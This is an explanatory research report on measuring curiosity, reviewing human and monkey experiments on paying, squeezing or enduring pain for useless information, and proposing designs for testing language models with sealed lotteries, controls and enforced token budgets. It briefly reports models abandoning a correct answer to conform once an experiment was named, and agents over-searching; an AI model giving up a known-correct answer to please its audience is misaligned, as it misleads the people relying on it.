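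Goh and colleagues prefer effort to money because even a small fee puts many people off and a cent matters more to some people than to others. Demand falls more gradually with effort, which makes it easier to see the point at which a person stops choosing the information. The separate squeezing task is also worth copying, since it measures sensitivity to effort without relying on the choices that the experimenter wants to explain.

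Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested whether people become less curious about an answer when it takes more time and effort to get. In three preregistered experiments, 419 people considered trivia questions whose answers would take either very little time and effort or a lot. The difference affected whether they decided to seek the answers, but not how curious they said they were. If their reports are accurate, people who decide an answer takes too much time and effort may still be just as curious about it. This supports using prices to measure curiosity, because the results would be harder to interpret if raising the price also made people less curious.

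### Pain

Paying a few cents or squeezing firmly may not bother people much, so Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *When knowledge hurts*, asked 40 people to accept painful heat on the forearm. They first raised the temperature until each participant reported low, moderate and high pain, at averages of 38.3, 42.0 and 45.8 °C.

On each trial, the participant saw two amounts of points she could win on a coin flip, but not which amount went with which side. If she accepted the heat, she learned this before the flip, so she could see what she had won when the coin landed. If she declined, she saw how the coin landed but never learned the amount. She got the points either way, and declining did not shorten the trial.

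Participants accepted even high pain on nearly half of the trials. According to the fitted model, each step up in pain cut the odds of acceptance by about three-quarters. The points were worth very little, since participants expected at most 10 Australian dollars for all 96 trials, or about 10 cents a trial.

Participants were also more willing to accept pain when the average prize was larger and when the two amounts were further apart. Differences in entropy can't explain this, because every trial used a fair coin and so had one bit of entropy. People seem to care about how much money is at stake as well as how uncertain they are.

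The results are not directly comparable with those for money and effort, where people spent money or effort to learn something a few seconds early. In this experiment, anyone who declined the pain never found out. That may have made the information more attractive, so the experiment doesn't necessarily show that people would endure the same pain just to end a short wait.

Scores on a curiosity questionnaire did not predict who accepted the heat. More anxious people accepted low pain more often, with correlations of about 0.35, but not moderate or high pain. Bode and colleagues warn against reading much into this because the study had only 40 participants. Still, the results suggest that people who describe themselves as more curious are not always more willing to accept pain for information.

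Lau and colleagues asked people to risk pain, in an experiment that FitzGibbon and colleagues review. Participants saw magic tricks, trivia questions and items of food, and could accept a risk of electric shock for a chance to get the secret of the trick, the answer or the food. When they accepted, the food activated some of the same reward regions deep in the brain as the tricks and questions did. The comparison with food shows whether people treat information like something else they are known to want.

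FitzGibbon and colleagues also describe a study by Hsee and Ruan, who gave people joke pens, some of which delivered a small shock when clicked. People were more likely to click the pens if they didn't know which ones gave shocks. This seems to be weaker evidence that people will accept pain in exchange for information. The shock was part of what people found out by clicking, so the experimenters could not make it stronger without also changing the information. People might also have clicked out of boredom, and the study had no equally painful option that revealed nothing.

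### Time

FitzGibbon and colleagues report that Kang found people will also wait for the answers to trivia questions, and will wait longer when they feel more curious. Marvin and Shohamy found that people were more likely to wait for answers they rated as positive or negative than for answers they rated as neutral.

Trivia experiments cover a wider range of curiosity than lotteries do, but they don't fully meet the condition that the information be useless. A person who learns a fact might use it later in a quiz or a conversation. This is hard to rule out with human participants because they can remember the fact after the experiment ends.

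Making people wait for information is also an odd way to test how much they want it. A participant who has set aside an hour for an experiment may not mind spending another ten seconds on a question. Waiting is almost impossible to use with a lottery, because the main benefit of advance information is learning the result sooner. If participants had to wait ten seconds for news that would arrive in ten seconds anyway, they would gain nothing by requesting it.

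### What people are paying for

People gave something up in all these experiments, but they may have wanted different things in return. *Choosing increases the value of non-instrumental information* (2021) distinguishes the *cognitive value* of information, which is the uncertainty it resolves, from its *hedonic value*, which is how a person expects it to make them feel. Researchers have also suggested more specific motives, many of which predict different choices as the chance of winning changes.

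| What the person wants | Demand as the chance of winning rises from 0% to 100% | What else should affect demand |
|---|---|---|
| Less uncertainty | Highest at 50%, and equal at 20% and 80% | Whether the news is likely to be good should not matter |
| Good news | Rises with the chance of winning | News about gains should attract more interest than news about losses |
| Pleasant anticipation | Rises at first, but falls near 100% if the pleasure depends on surprise | The news must come early enough to enjoy |
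| Relief from an uncertain wait | Highest near 50% | Demand should disappear if the result comes immediately |
| Confidence in a decision | Depends on how far the news could change her confidence | Demand should disappear after the decision |
| Closing a gap in her knowledge | None at 0% or 100%, where there is no gap | She must know enough to notice what is missing |

The results of Goh and colleagues fit a mixture of the first two motives. Demand for information was highest when the outcome was uncertain, but it was also higher at a 90% chance of winning than at 10%, although the outcome is equally uncertain in both cases. Daddaoua and colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys. A simpler model that gave both motives the same weight fitted the human choices much worse.

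People differed in how much each motive mattered to them. Of the 26 participants, 23 preferred information that was likely to be good, and those who cared more about reducing uncertainty also tended to care more about good news. An experimenter who looked only at the total number of purchases could therefore conclude that someone strongly disliked uncertainty when they instead strongly liked good news.

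*The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (2025) adds evidence that people seek good news. Participants generally wanted to learn outcomes they could not affect. Their desire to know was stronger when the outcome was positive, when it was more probable and when the information cost less. Probability mattered less for losses than for gains. A desire to reduce uncertainty would not by itself explain this difference.

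Yet people don't always prefer to hear about the good possibilities. Eliaz and Schotter ran a version of their game with three urns, which gave a high, medium or low chance that the money was in box A. Participants could pay to ask whether the computer had picked one particular urn. More people asked about the low urn than about the high one. In the version where 56% of people paid, 72% of the buyers asked about the low urn.

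Eliaz and Schotter interpret this as a wish to rule out the worst case before deciding. This need not contradict Goh and colleagues, because someone who asks about the low urn has a two-thirds chance of hearing that the computer did not pick it, and may be hoping for that reassurance. Participants could also pay to learn whether the computer had picked the middle urn, which served as a kind of uninformative control because the answer would not change their overall chance of winning. Only 5 of the 32 participants ever paid for it.

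The evidence on waiting is less clear. In their second experiment, with 40 new participants, Bennett and colleagues turned over a card every one, three or five seconds. People bought the information slightly more often when the cards turned quickly. If they had mainly wanted to escape a long wait, they should have valued the information most when the cards turned slowly, because they otherwise spent 30 seconds not knowing. But slow cards also reveal the information slowly, so people who paid still spent a good part of the wait in doubt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a longer wait from the effect of a slower answer.

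Pleasant anticipation can't be the whole explanation either. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred to find out early about an electric shock they could not avoid. People don't look forward to shocks, so they presumably wanted to end the uncertainty or prepare themselves.

The knowledge-gap theory of curiosity is harder to test with a lottery. According to *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026), the theory holds that people become curious when they notice a difference between what they know and what they want to know. Curiosity should therefore be strongest in people who know a moderate amount about a subject, because those who know nothing may not realise that anything is missing, and those who know nearly everything have little left to learn. But in a lottery, the experimenter tells everyone exactly what they don't know, so everyone notices the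 gap.

Trivia questions suit this theory better, but the results conflict. According to FitzGibbon and colleagues, some studies find that people are most curious when they feel close to an answer, others when they know a moderate amount, and others when they know very little. The choice of information therefore matters in any new test. A subject might refuse to pay for an obscure fact because she knows too little to care about it, but readily pay for the one name missing from a list she had almost completed.

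### Why people sometimes prefer not to know

Information can upset people as well as please them. Goh and colleagues note that some people would rather not learn the result of a medical test that might be bad, or check their investments when the market is falling. Their avoidance is more striking because the information could have practical use, since a patient could seek treatment and an investor could sell.

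The formula from the squeezing experiment shows how this can happen. For an average participant with a 10% chance of winning, removing the uncertainty is worth about 0.85 cents. The likelihood of bad news subtracts 0.24 cents, so she would still like to know. If good and bad news mattered five times as much to her, the likelihood of bad news would subtract 1.2 cents. The information would then be worth about −0.35 cents, and she should be willing to pay up to 0.35 cents to avoid hearing it. At a 90% chance of winning, the same person would pay about 2 cents to find out.

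Waiting gives her a reason to do this, because if she learns now that she has probably lost, she will lose her hope for the rest of the wait and gain nothing. Even if she ignores the news when she makes decisions, it will still affect how she feels.

People also seek information that they have reason to expect will hurt. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama gave people a game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon and had to stop before it burst. Afterwards, participants could find out how much more they could have won. The safe limit was random in each round, so knowing this could not help them in later rounds, and it was likely to cause regret. They still paid money, made an effort and accepted delays to find out, and finding out made them feel worse.

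To explain such choices, FitzGibbon and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between *wanting* something and *liking* it. An addict may feel a strong urge to take a drug that she no longer enjoys, and a person may feel a similar urge to get an answer that she expects to dislike. They suggest that this urge is strongest when the answer is available immediately, citing experiments by Kruger and Evans in which people were more willing to seek negative information if they could have it at once, and if it was for themselves instead of someone else.

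This account is plausible but hard to test. Hunger makes people want food more, and an equivalent for information would be a bodily state that reliably makes them want answers more. FitzGibbon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly identified such a state. Uncertainty is the obvious candidate, but explanations that don't involve a separate urge also include it.

Most of these experiments let people pay to learn an answer but not to avoid learning it, which makes curiosity harder to measure. Someone who doesn't care about the answer and someone who dreads it will both decline, so both will appear to have a willingness to pay of zero. An experimenter could tell them apart by also offering a small payment for hearing the answer, which the indifferent person should accept and the one who dreads it should refuse.

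## Choosing information the model cannot use

A monkey in the two-colour task learns over hundreds of trials that the informative colour brings no extra water, but a language model usually gets one description of the rules and no practice. The model has also learned from many exams, puzzles and requests for help, in which the information provided nearly always matters. An experimenter therefore has to remove any real use for the information and also deal with uses the model may wrongly infer.

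### How useless information can seem useful

In an exam, questions usually follow a passage of text. A model may therefore buy the result of a locked bet in case the next message asks about it. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) separates this motive from the wish to know in a formula for how much an agent values asking a question. In outline:

value of asking = ψ × I − λ × C + τ × L − φ × O

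I is the immediate value of reducing uncertainty, C is the cost of asking, L is the value the answer may have later, and O is the value of leaving the question open. The Greek letters are the weights the agent gives these terms. Suppose all four weights are 1, O is zero, I is 2 points and L is 3. The agent will then pay up to 5 points for the answer. An experimenter who wrongly assumes that L is zero will attribute all 5 points to curiosity, although only 2 come from it.

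A model may also look something up only because that is what diligent assistants do. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions had no answer, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. The tool raised the average share of answerable questions that the models answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Models often kept searching after it had stopped helping, especially those that reason at length before answering. The researchers note that training often rewards a model only for its final answer, which would give it little reason to skip a search that might help.

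Models that use tools over a series of steps, known as *agents*, seem to open files in much the same way. *Read and Ignore* (2026) examined agents in simulated public-service settings. When their instructions let them choose what to do, they read the main records in 96.9% of runs, but most runs produced nothing. When they had to write a summary of the records, they read them in only 50% of runs. Across the whole study, the agents used 27.3% of their turns to reread files. An agent learns little by rereading a file, so a high rate of opening files is poor evidence that it wants to know what they contain.

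The model also has to rely on the experimenter's assurance that the outcome is fixed, and its training data includes many puzzles in which such assurances are misleading. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car, so information that arrives after the first choice is useful. A model trained on many versions of this puzzle might reasonably treat a "locked" bet as one it may be able to change after seeing the result.

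Finally, the model may read the offer as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges a line's length after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, stating the correct answer and then overriding it. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt.

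Bose points out that the model may have recognised the experiment or just treated its name as an instruction. Either would spoil a curiosity test, so the prompt shouldn't mention curiosity or information seeking. The textbook version of the task produced no conformity when the prompt didn't name the experiment, which is mildly reassuring. But training data presumably also includes descriptions of experiments with lotteries and early results, so inventing a new setting would be sensible. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, conformity in the named version fell from 83.3% to 39.2%.

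Leaving out the name doesn't completely remove the hint. People seldom offer to reveal something unless they think the listener might want to know it, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept the offer for that reason alone. The uninformative control helps because the experimenter can offer it in exactly the same way.

### Four kinds of information to offer

An experimenter could offer a model many things, but most of them resemble one of these four:

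| Information | Use that could remain | Does the model already know it? | How to remove the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of a sealed lottery | Predicting later lotteries, or changing the bet if it isn't really locked | No, if the draw is random | Make each draw independent, commit to the result in advance, and make the offer after the last bet |
| The answer to a trivia question already marked | Answering similar questions, or correcting a mistake | Often | Record the score first, ask no more questions, and choose facts newer than the model's training data |
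| The end of a story | Summarising or discussing the story | Possibly, if somebody has published it | Write a new story, and collect any summary before the offer |
| A file unrelated to the task | Finding instructions or facts that help with the task | Usually not, though the file's name may give it away | Accept the finished task before offering the file |

The lottery is probably the best place to start, because the model can't know the result and the experimenter can calculate exactly how uncertain the model should be. The experimenter can also change the odds to distinguish a wish to resolve uncertainty from a wish for good news, as Daddaoua and colleagues did with monkeys.

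To show that the result is fixed, the experimenter can put a *hash* of it in the prompt. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and in practice no one can work backwards from it to the text. Once the result is revealed, anyone can hash it and check that the hashes match. However, a lottery has only two results, so a model that can run code could hash "win" and "lose", see which one matches, and learn the result without paying. The experimenter can prevent this by adding a long random string to the result before hashing it, and revealing the string only at the end. A model that can't run code has no practical way to check the hash, so the hash gives it no more proof than the experimenter's word would.

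Wanting the answer to a trivia question is closer to what people usually mean by curiosity, but a language model can already answer many such questions. To find suitable ones, the experimenter can ask each question in, say, 50 separate runs and favor those on which the model's answers vary. If the model gives the same correct answer 49 times, it would learn almost nothing from seeing it. Even after the score is final, a model may choose to see the answer so that it can correct what it told the user. That would be conscientious, but the test is meant to detect curiosity.

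Models have one advantage over people as subjects for this test, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights. After the session ends, the model keeps nothing unless the system saves notes for later sessions or the developer trains on the transcript. The prompt should therefore say, truthfully, that the system saves no notes.

After a model accepts the offer, the experimenter should show it the result and let it write a short closing message that nobody scores. A model processes text only to produce more text. Putting the offer in the very last turn would ensure that nothing could follow it, but a model that accepted would never read the result and so would have bought nothing. A model that declines should also get to write a closing message, so that the chance to say more doesn't become a reason to buy.

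A model has less practical reason to buy the ending of a story, provided that the experimenter wrote the story for the experiment and has already collected any work based on it. A story also meets Ajuwon and colleagues' requirement that a curious subject want to know about things other than its next reward. But nobody can say how many bits of information an ending contains, and the model may be able to guess the ending. A suitable control might be a paragraph of similar length, repeated from earlier in the story and offered at the same price. If the model buys both story endings and lottery results, its purchases are less likely to depend on some peculiarity of gambling prompts.

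The unrelated file is the weakest of the four options because an agent can't be sure that a file is irrelevant until it has read it, and opening an unknown file is often good practice. If an experimenter uses one, a file that the agent has already read would make a good uninformative control. The rereading in *Read and Ignore* suggests that some agents would request the already-read file too.

### The missing-letter game

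The existing study closest to this test uses a word game that psychologists designed for people. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, gave the game to models as follows:

1. The model sees a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing, and tries to complete it to earn a bonus.
2. If its guess is wrong, the experimenters don't tell it so. The prompt says that the guess may be wrong and asks whether the model needs to check the correct answer.
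3. The model picks one of four replies, which range from "Very need, tell me the answer now" to "No need, I know the answer", and gives a reason.

The researchers used 60 words and repeated each one ten times. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, and smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, InternLM and Qwen families, all of which are now more than a year old.

*Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that models asked for the answer in 70% to 80% of cases and people in 37.8%. The published version shows the rates only in a chart, but also describes models as strong information seekers. The figure for people comes from published psychology research, so the people in it may not have received quite the same offer as the models.

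The comparison with people is also hard to interpret because the replies combine confidence with curiosity. Both replies that decline the answer state that the model knows or may know it, so a model that has no idea what the word is and isn't curious about it has no suitable reply. Models might also ask for the answer more often than people because they are worse at the puzzle. They process text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so filling in single letters may be unusually difficult for them.

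Wang and colleagues also gave the models a curiosity questionnaire with 24 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. On enjoyment of new knowledge and experiences, GPT-4o averaged 6.58 and DeepSeek V3.1 scored the maximum every time, while people averaged 5.03. All the models scored below people on thrill seeking. Some models' ratings were not very consistent from one statement to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61 on a measure of consistency, while people scored between 0.80 and 0.90 in every part of the questionnaire.

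The models' answers also depended on wording. Qwen2.5-7B's curiosity scores changed substantially when the researchers told it either that it was a curious student or that it should play a human with no emotions. They also examined the model layer by layer and found that high curiosity scores emerged only in the last few layers. They conclude that the models' behaviour does not reflect intrinsic curiosity and more likely comes from fitting human data and from safety training.

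The earlier version used the same average questionnaire scores to conclude nearly the opposite, that models are generally more curious than people. The later conclusion is more cautious, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. A person asked to play someone without emotions would also change her questionnaire answers, and we wouldn't infer that she had no curiosity of her own. Many answers that have nothing to do with curiosity might also emerge only in a model's last layers, where its next token is determined. The role-playing test used the questionnaire and one small model, so it doesn't show whether requests in the word game are equally sensitive to wording.

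It isn't clear whether seeing the answer in the word game was free. According to the main text of the published paper, looking does not affect any external reward, but the prompt in its appendix includes a warning that the model will lose part of its bonus if it looks. The prompt doesn't give the size of this loss, and the researchers never varied it, so we can't tell whether it affected the models' choices or how large it would have to be before they stopped asking for the answer.

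The game didn't rule out practical motives either. An offer to "check" an answer suggests that the model might still be able to correct it, and a model that expected more words could have wanted to know how well it was doing. The researchers also didn't include an uninformative control. A model might therefore have asked because it wanted to know the word, because it doubted its guess, or because it had just read in the prompt that the guess might be wrong.

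### Checking that the model sees no use for the information

An experimenter can look for hidden uses of the information by asking the model about them in a separate set of runs. The prompt is the same up to the offer, but instead of choosing, the model is asked to list anything it could do better with the information and whether seeing it could improve its score or its remaining work. If its answers in many runs mention a possible later question, the experimenter needs to rewrite the prompt. The runs should be separate because asking about uses may change the choice, as it may have done when Eliaz and Schotter made people work out in advance what they would do with each answer.

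De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, show how to get such ratings without relying on a single written reply. They asked 11 models whether a short argument was worth pursuing for a particular purpose and recorded the probability each model gave to "Yes". They repeated this for 142 arguments and 71 debate topics to see how an argument's rating changed when only the purpose changed.

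One argument was about how hard it is to form majorities in a multi-party system. All 11 models gave it a probability of at least 0.84 when the topic was whether to adopt such a system. When the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, the smallest Llama model gave it 0.97 and all three Qwen models gave it about zero. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. An experimenter should therefore get the ratings from the model being tested, since another model may rate information as useful when this one does not.

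However, the question would need to change from whether the information is worth having to whether it could help, because a curious model might answer that useless information is worth pursuing. Some models also answer yes readily. The smallest Llama model gave the multi-party argument a probability of 0.43 for a debate about capital punishment, where most of the others gave about zero. The experimenter can allow for this by including one obviously useful item and one obviously useless one.

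These ratings are a model's reports about itself and may not match what it does, so the experimenter should also deliberately make the information useful and see whether purchases rise. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) varied the usefulness of information for people in a similar way. Participants could pay for information about a school. In one experiment they had no chance of getting in, so the information had no instrumental value, but about 17% still offered to pay for it. The same people tended to pay more in an experiment where the information could be useful.

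In the sealed lottery, the experimenter can give the result instrumental value by offering it at the same price but letting the model change its bet afterwards. AI researchers have also built more realistic tasks in which information is worth its cost. *The Curious Language Model*, for example, describes a method for choosing sources of information in a simulated medical diagnosis by weighing how much each is likely to reveal against its cost. The paper uses "curious" to describe seeking information that helps with a decision, so success at such a task would not be evidence of curiosity in the sense used in this report.

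A model may fail this check even when it is trying to do well, because models often overlook useful information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed complete solutions to tasks where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, agents saw documentation stating that a command would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. (Some may have regarded using it as cheating, which would be a different problem.) The prompt for the useful version should therefore state explicitly that the model can change its bet after seeing the result.

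The experimenter then compares three purchase rates, all at the same price. Suppose the model buys the useful result 90% of the time and the useless result 40% of the time. If it also buys the uninformative control 40% of the time, it probably buys the useless result just out of a habit of accepting offers. If it buys the control only 5% of the time, it seems to want the result even when it can't use it. If it instead buys the useful and useless results equally often, it may not have understood that one of them is useless.

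Even the most promising of these patterns could occur because the model still treats the result as possibly useful. To test for this, the experimenter can add assurances one at a time, such as that the score is final or that no more questions will follow. If purchases of the useless result fall from 40% to 15% when the prompt rules out more questions, most of the original purchases probably depended on the possibility of another question. The experimenter should add the same assurances to the control offer, because a long list of reasons why information is useless may also read as advice not to buy it.

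## Choosing a cost that matters to the model

A thirsty monkey that gives up water for advance information stays thirstier than it needed to be. But if a prompt tells a language model that seeing a result will deduct 20 points, the model may lose nothing, because the points don't buy anything or affect how well its next task goes.

Experimenters can make water valuable to a monkey by restricting how much it drinks beforehand. A model has no bodily needs, but post-training gives it tendencies to finish tasks, answer correctly and follow instructions. So an experimenter looking for something a model would avoid losing should probably start with what the model needs to do its work.

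### What makes a cost real

The 20 points are only a stated cost. Suppose instead that software stops the model after 4,000 tokens, and that seeing the result uses 500 of them. This is a real cost, because it leaves the model fewer tokens to work out its answer.

A model may respond to a stated cost and ignore a real one. It may protect useless points because points are worth having in the games and exams in its training data. It may also fail to track how many tokens it has left and waste ones it needs. A curiosity test therefore needs a real cost that the model tries to avoid.

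An experimenter can check the second condition by having the model choose between two versions of a task that are identical except that one gives it 500 fewer tokens. The experimenter repeats this many times, swapping the order and labels of the options. If the model avoids the loss in 95 of 100 runs, the cost has some influence on its choices. If it avoids the loss only about half the time, a cost in tokens would measure nothing. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to save tokens, because the model might then avoid the loss only to follow instructions.

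Passing this check doesn't show that the cost matters much. Most people would rather keep a penny than throw it away, but a penny is too small a price to reveal how much they want something. The experimenter still has to find out whether purchases fall as the price rises, especially since some models accept guaranteed losses.

Real costs also create a timing problem. The safest way to make information useless is to offer it after the model has finished all its work, but a model with no work left has no use for tokens either. The experimenter can solve this by leaving the model some work that is unrelated to the information. For example, the model might bet on a sealed lottery, be offered the result in exchange for tokens, and then solve a maths problem where tokens are useful but the lottery result isn't.

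### Points and purchased tokens

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, introduced points trade-offs in prompts. They adapted the idea from research on animals, which will sometimes put up with more extreme temperatures to get better food. In their game, a model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but they told it that picking 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain. They varied the stated intensity of the pain from 1 to 10 and ran each version 50 times on each of nine models.

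As the pain increased, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched from mostly picking 3 to mostly avoiding it. Each extra step on the pain scale cut the odds of picking 3 by 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 80% for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 chose avoiding pain over earning points, however mild the pain was.

In another version, picking 2 brought pleasure instead. This is closer to trading points for information, because the model gives up a point to get something. GPT-4o gave up the point more often when promised more pleasure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept choosing the extra point. The model always had to give up one point, and the researchers varied the pleasure it got in return, whereas a curiosity test would keep the information the same and vary the number of points.

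Keeling and colleagues also ran the game without any pain or pleasure, and all nine models picked 3 every time. The prompt had told the models that their goal was to maximise points, so this result doesn't show that they valued points. The researchers interpret it only as evidence that the models could follow the rules. The same instruction would make a curiosity test hard to interpret, because a model that wanted the information might keep its points to obey the prompt, and buying the information would mean disobeying it.

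Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to pay models with something more substantial. In December 2022 they offered four OpenAI models tokens that the experimenters would buy from OpenAI to use the model's services. They first checked whether the models would take the tokens when nobody else was involved, then tested whether the models would share them.

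They did this with two prompts. In one, the model got no tokens by default but could accept any number up to a maximum. In the other, it got the maximum by default but could refuse some of it. A model that wanted tokens would answer the first prompt with the maximum and the second with zero. They ran each prompt with every whole-number maximum from 10 to 1,000, which gave 1,982 decisions per model.

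The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took as many tokens as it could in 92% of its intelligible replies. The other three did so in 16% to 19%. Two prompts were necessary, as the results for text-babbage-001 show. It took the maximum in 37% of its replies to the first prompt but in under 1% of its replies to the second. An experimenter using only the first prompt might have concluded that this model had a moderate interest in tokens, when it may have been repeating large numbers from the prompt.

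When text-davinci-003 could share its tokens, it typically gave away about 30% of them, and it gave more to other AI models than to the experimenter or a charity. Johnson and Obradovich describe this as consistent with altruism and recognise that sharing would mean little if the model hadn't first shown that it would take tokens for itself.

This is a better check than the one by Keeling and colleagues, because the prompts didn't tell the models to collect tokens. However, the tokens weren't a real cost to the models. Buying them cost the experimenters money, but the models had no task that required them. Like points, the tokens existed for the models only as words in the prompt. A human participant can spend her earnings after the experiment, but text-davinci-003 answered each prompt separately and had no use for tokens it had earned earlier.

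### Four rooms and 200 coins

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025; updated 2026) reports the most detailed experiment in which models gave something up to get what they seemed to like. Tagliabue and Dung first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about, and noted the subjects each model mentioned most. The two Claude 4 models often chose consciousness.

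They then placed each model in a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters from users. One room had letters about the model's favourite subjects. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. A session with fees went as follows:

1. The model toured the rooms and saw the first 25 words of every letter.
2. It then moved around freely, choosing whether to enter a room, read a letter or wait. It replied to every letter it read.
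3. After it had read four letters, a message announced that it had 200 free coins and that rooms now charged for entry. The favourite subjects cost 20 coins, the coding problems and repetitive tasks cost 10 each, and the criticism cost 2.

Each model completed 10 sessions with fees and 10 without. Sessions lasted 20 minutes for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and 10 minutes for Sonnet 3.7.

| Model | Favourite letters read per session, no fees | Favourite letters read per session, with fees | Favourite share, no fees | Favourite share, with fees |
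|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 of 10.7 | 6.0 of 16.6 | 43% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 of 17.4 | 3.8 of 13.7 | 56% | 28% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 2.7 of 10.2 | 3.3 of 12.2 | 26% | 27% |

With fees, Opus 4 read an average of 6.0 letters in the most expensive room and 4.0 in the cheapest (4.4 according to the paper's results for individual sessions). Sonnet 4 read 3.8 in the most expensive room and 3.6 in the cheapest. Tagliabue and Dung argue that the most expensive room's continued popularity suggests a strong preference, because a tenfold difference in price might have brought visits to it close to zero.

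When its favourite room charged for entry, Opus 4 took a smaller share of its letters from that room, about 36% compared with about 43% without the fee. It read more letters from the room, but only because it read more letters overall, so the increase doesn't show that the fee made them more attractive. The fall in share may be chance, since the share in individual sessions without fees ranged from 25% to 56% and there were only 10 sessions in each condition.

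Sonnet 4's share halved, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the fees may have confused it as well as deterred it. Tagliabue and Dung report that it often got stuck in loops during these sessions and didn't understand that it could stay in a room and keep reading after paying once. Sonnet 3.7 showed little preference for its supposed favourites even when they were free, so the experiment was unlikely to show what it would pay for them.

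The coins were a stated cost, and a weak one, because they bought only entry to rooms and the prompts gave the models no reason to save them. In the eight fee sessions for which the paper gives a final balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins, so it had little need to choose between rooms. Opus 4 also sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

The fee was for entering a room, not for each letter, so the difference in price was smaller than it looks. A model that paid 20 coins and read all 20 favourite letters would have spent one coin per letter, while a model that paid 2 coins and read only one critical letter would have spent two.

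The totals also include the four letters each model read before the fees began, which were nearly a quarter of the letters Opus 4 read in these sessions. The favourite room's share after the fees began could have been anywhere from under 20% to almost half, depending on which room those four letters came from. In one session Opus 4 ended with 198 coins, so it can't have paid the 20-coin fee, yet the results include four favourite letters from that session.

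Another version of the experiment paid the models to enter rooms, with 20 coins for the critical letters and 2 for the favourites. Sonnet 3.7 read an average of 5.8 critical letters and 2.3 favourites. It also walked in and out of the room that paid the most without reading anything, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in 10 minutes. Useless coins can evidently change what a model does, but this model's reading hardly changed when the rooms charged coins. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model that collects something will also avoid losing it.

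Even a perfect price for these letters would not measure curiosity, because the models had already seen how each letter began, and entering a room gave them a subject to write about as much as something to find out. Researchers could adapt the experiment by replacing the letters with sealed results and charging the model something it needs for each one.

### Tokens the model needs for its task

For a model that works through problems in writing, the most obvious way to make it give up something real for the reveal is to limit its tokens, because tokens used on the reveal can't be used for reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports the accuracy of six models under limits ranging from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell substantially as the limits tightened, though faster for some models than for others.

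Stating a token limit in the prompt is not enough to make tokens matter to the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt asked Qwen3-8B to reason for a set number of tokens on school-level maths problems. The model used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was about the same at every requested length, so losing a few hundred tokens would not have hurt its performance.

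The experimenter therefore needs software that enforces the limit. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes one way to do this. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning and makes it answer. The software should also reserve enough tokens for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) finds that when reasoning and answer share one tight limit, models can do worse with reasoning than without it. Without a reserve, a model in a curiosity test could solve the problem, run out of tokens before writing its answer, and wrongly appear to have sacrificed a great deal for the information.

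An experimenter can make the model give up tokens to see a lottery result. Suppose the model has already locked its bet and has 4,000 tokens left to solve an unrelated maths problem. If it looks at the result, the software lowers that limit to 3,500. The software has to do this because the word "win" takes up only a token or so.

Before offering any reveals, the experimenter gives the model many similar problems under each limit. Suppose that it solves 72% of them with 4,000 tokens and 68% with 3,500. Then:

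price of the reveal = accuracy with 4,000 tokens − accuracy with 3,500 tokens = 72% − 68% = 4 percentage points

A model that buys the result therefore gives up, on average, one correct answer in every 25 sessions. This figure is more meaningful than 500 tokens because it measures what the model loses by spending them.

The same 500 tokens can have a very different price under another limit, as these invented figures show.

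| Tokens before the purchase | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Price in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 80% | 80% | None |
| 4,000 | 3,500 | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |

An experimenter could use this to raise the price without changing the reveal or its token count. However, a model may behave differently under a tight limit for other reasons, so it would also help to vary the charge while keeping the starting limit the same.

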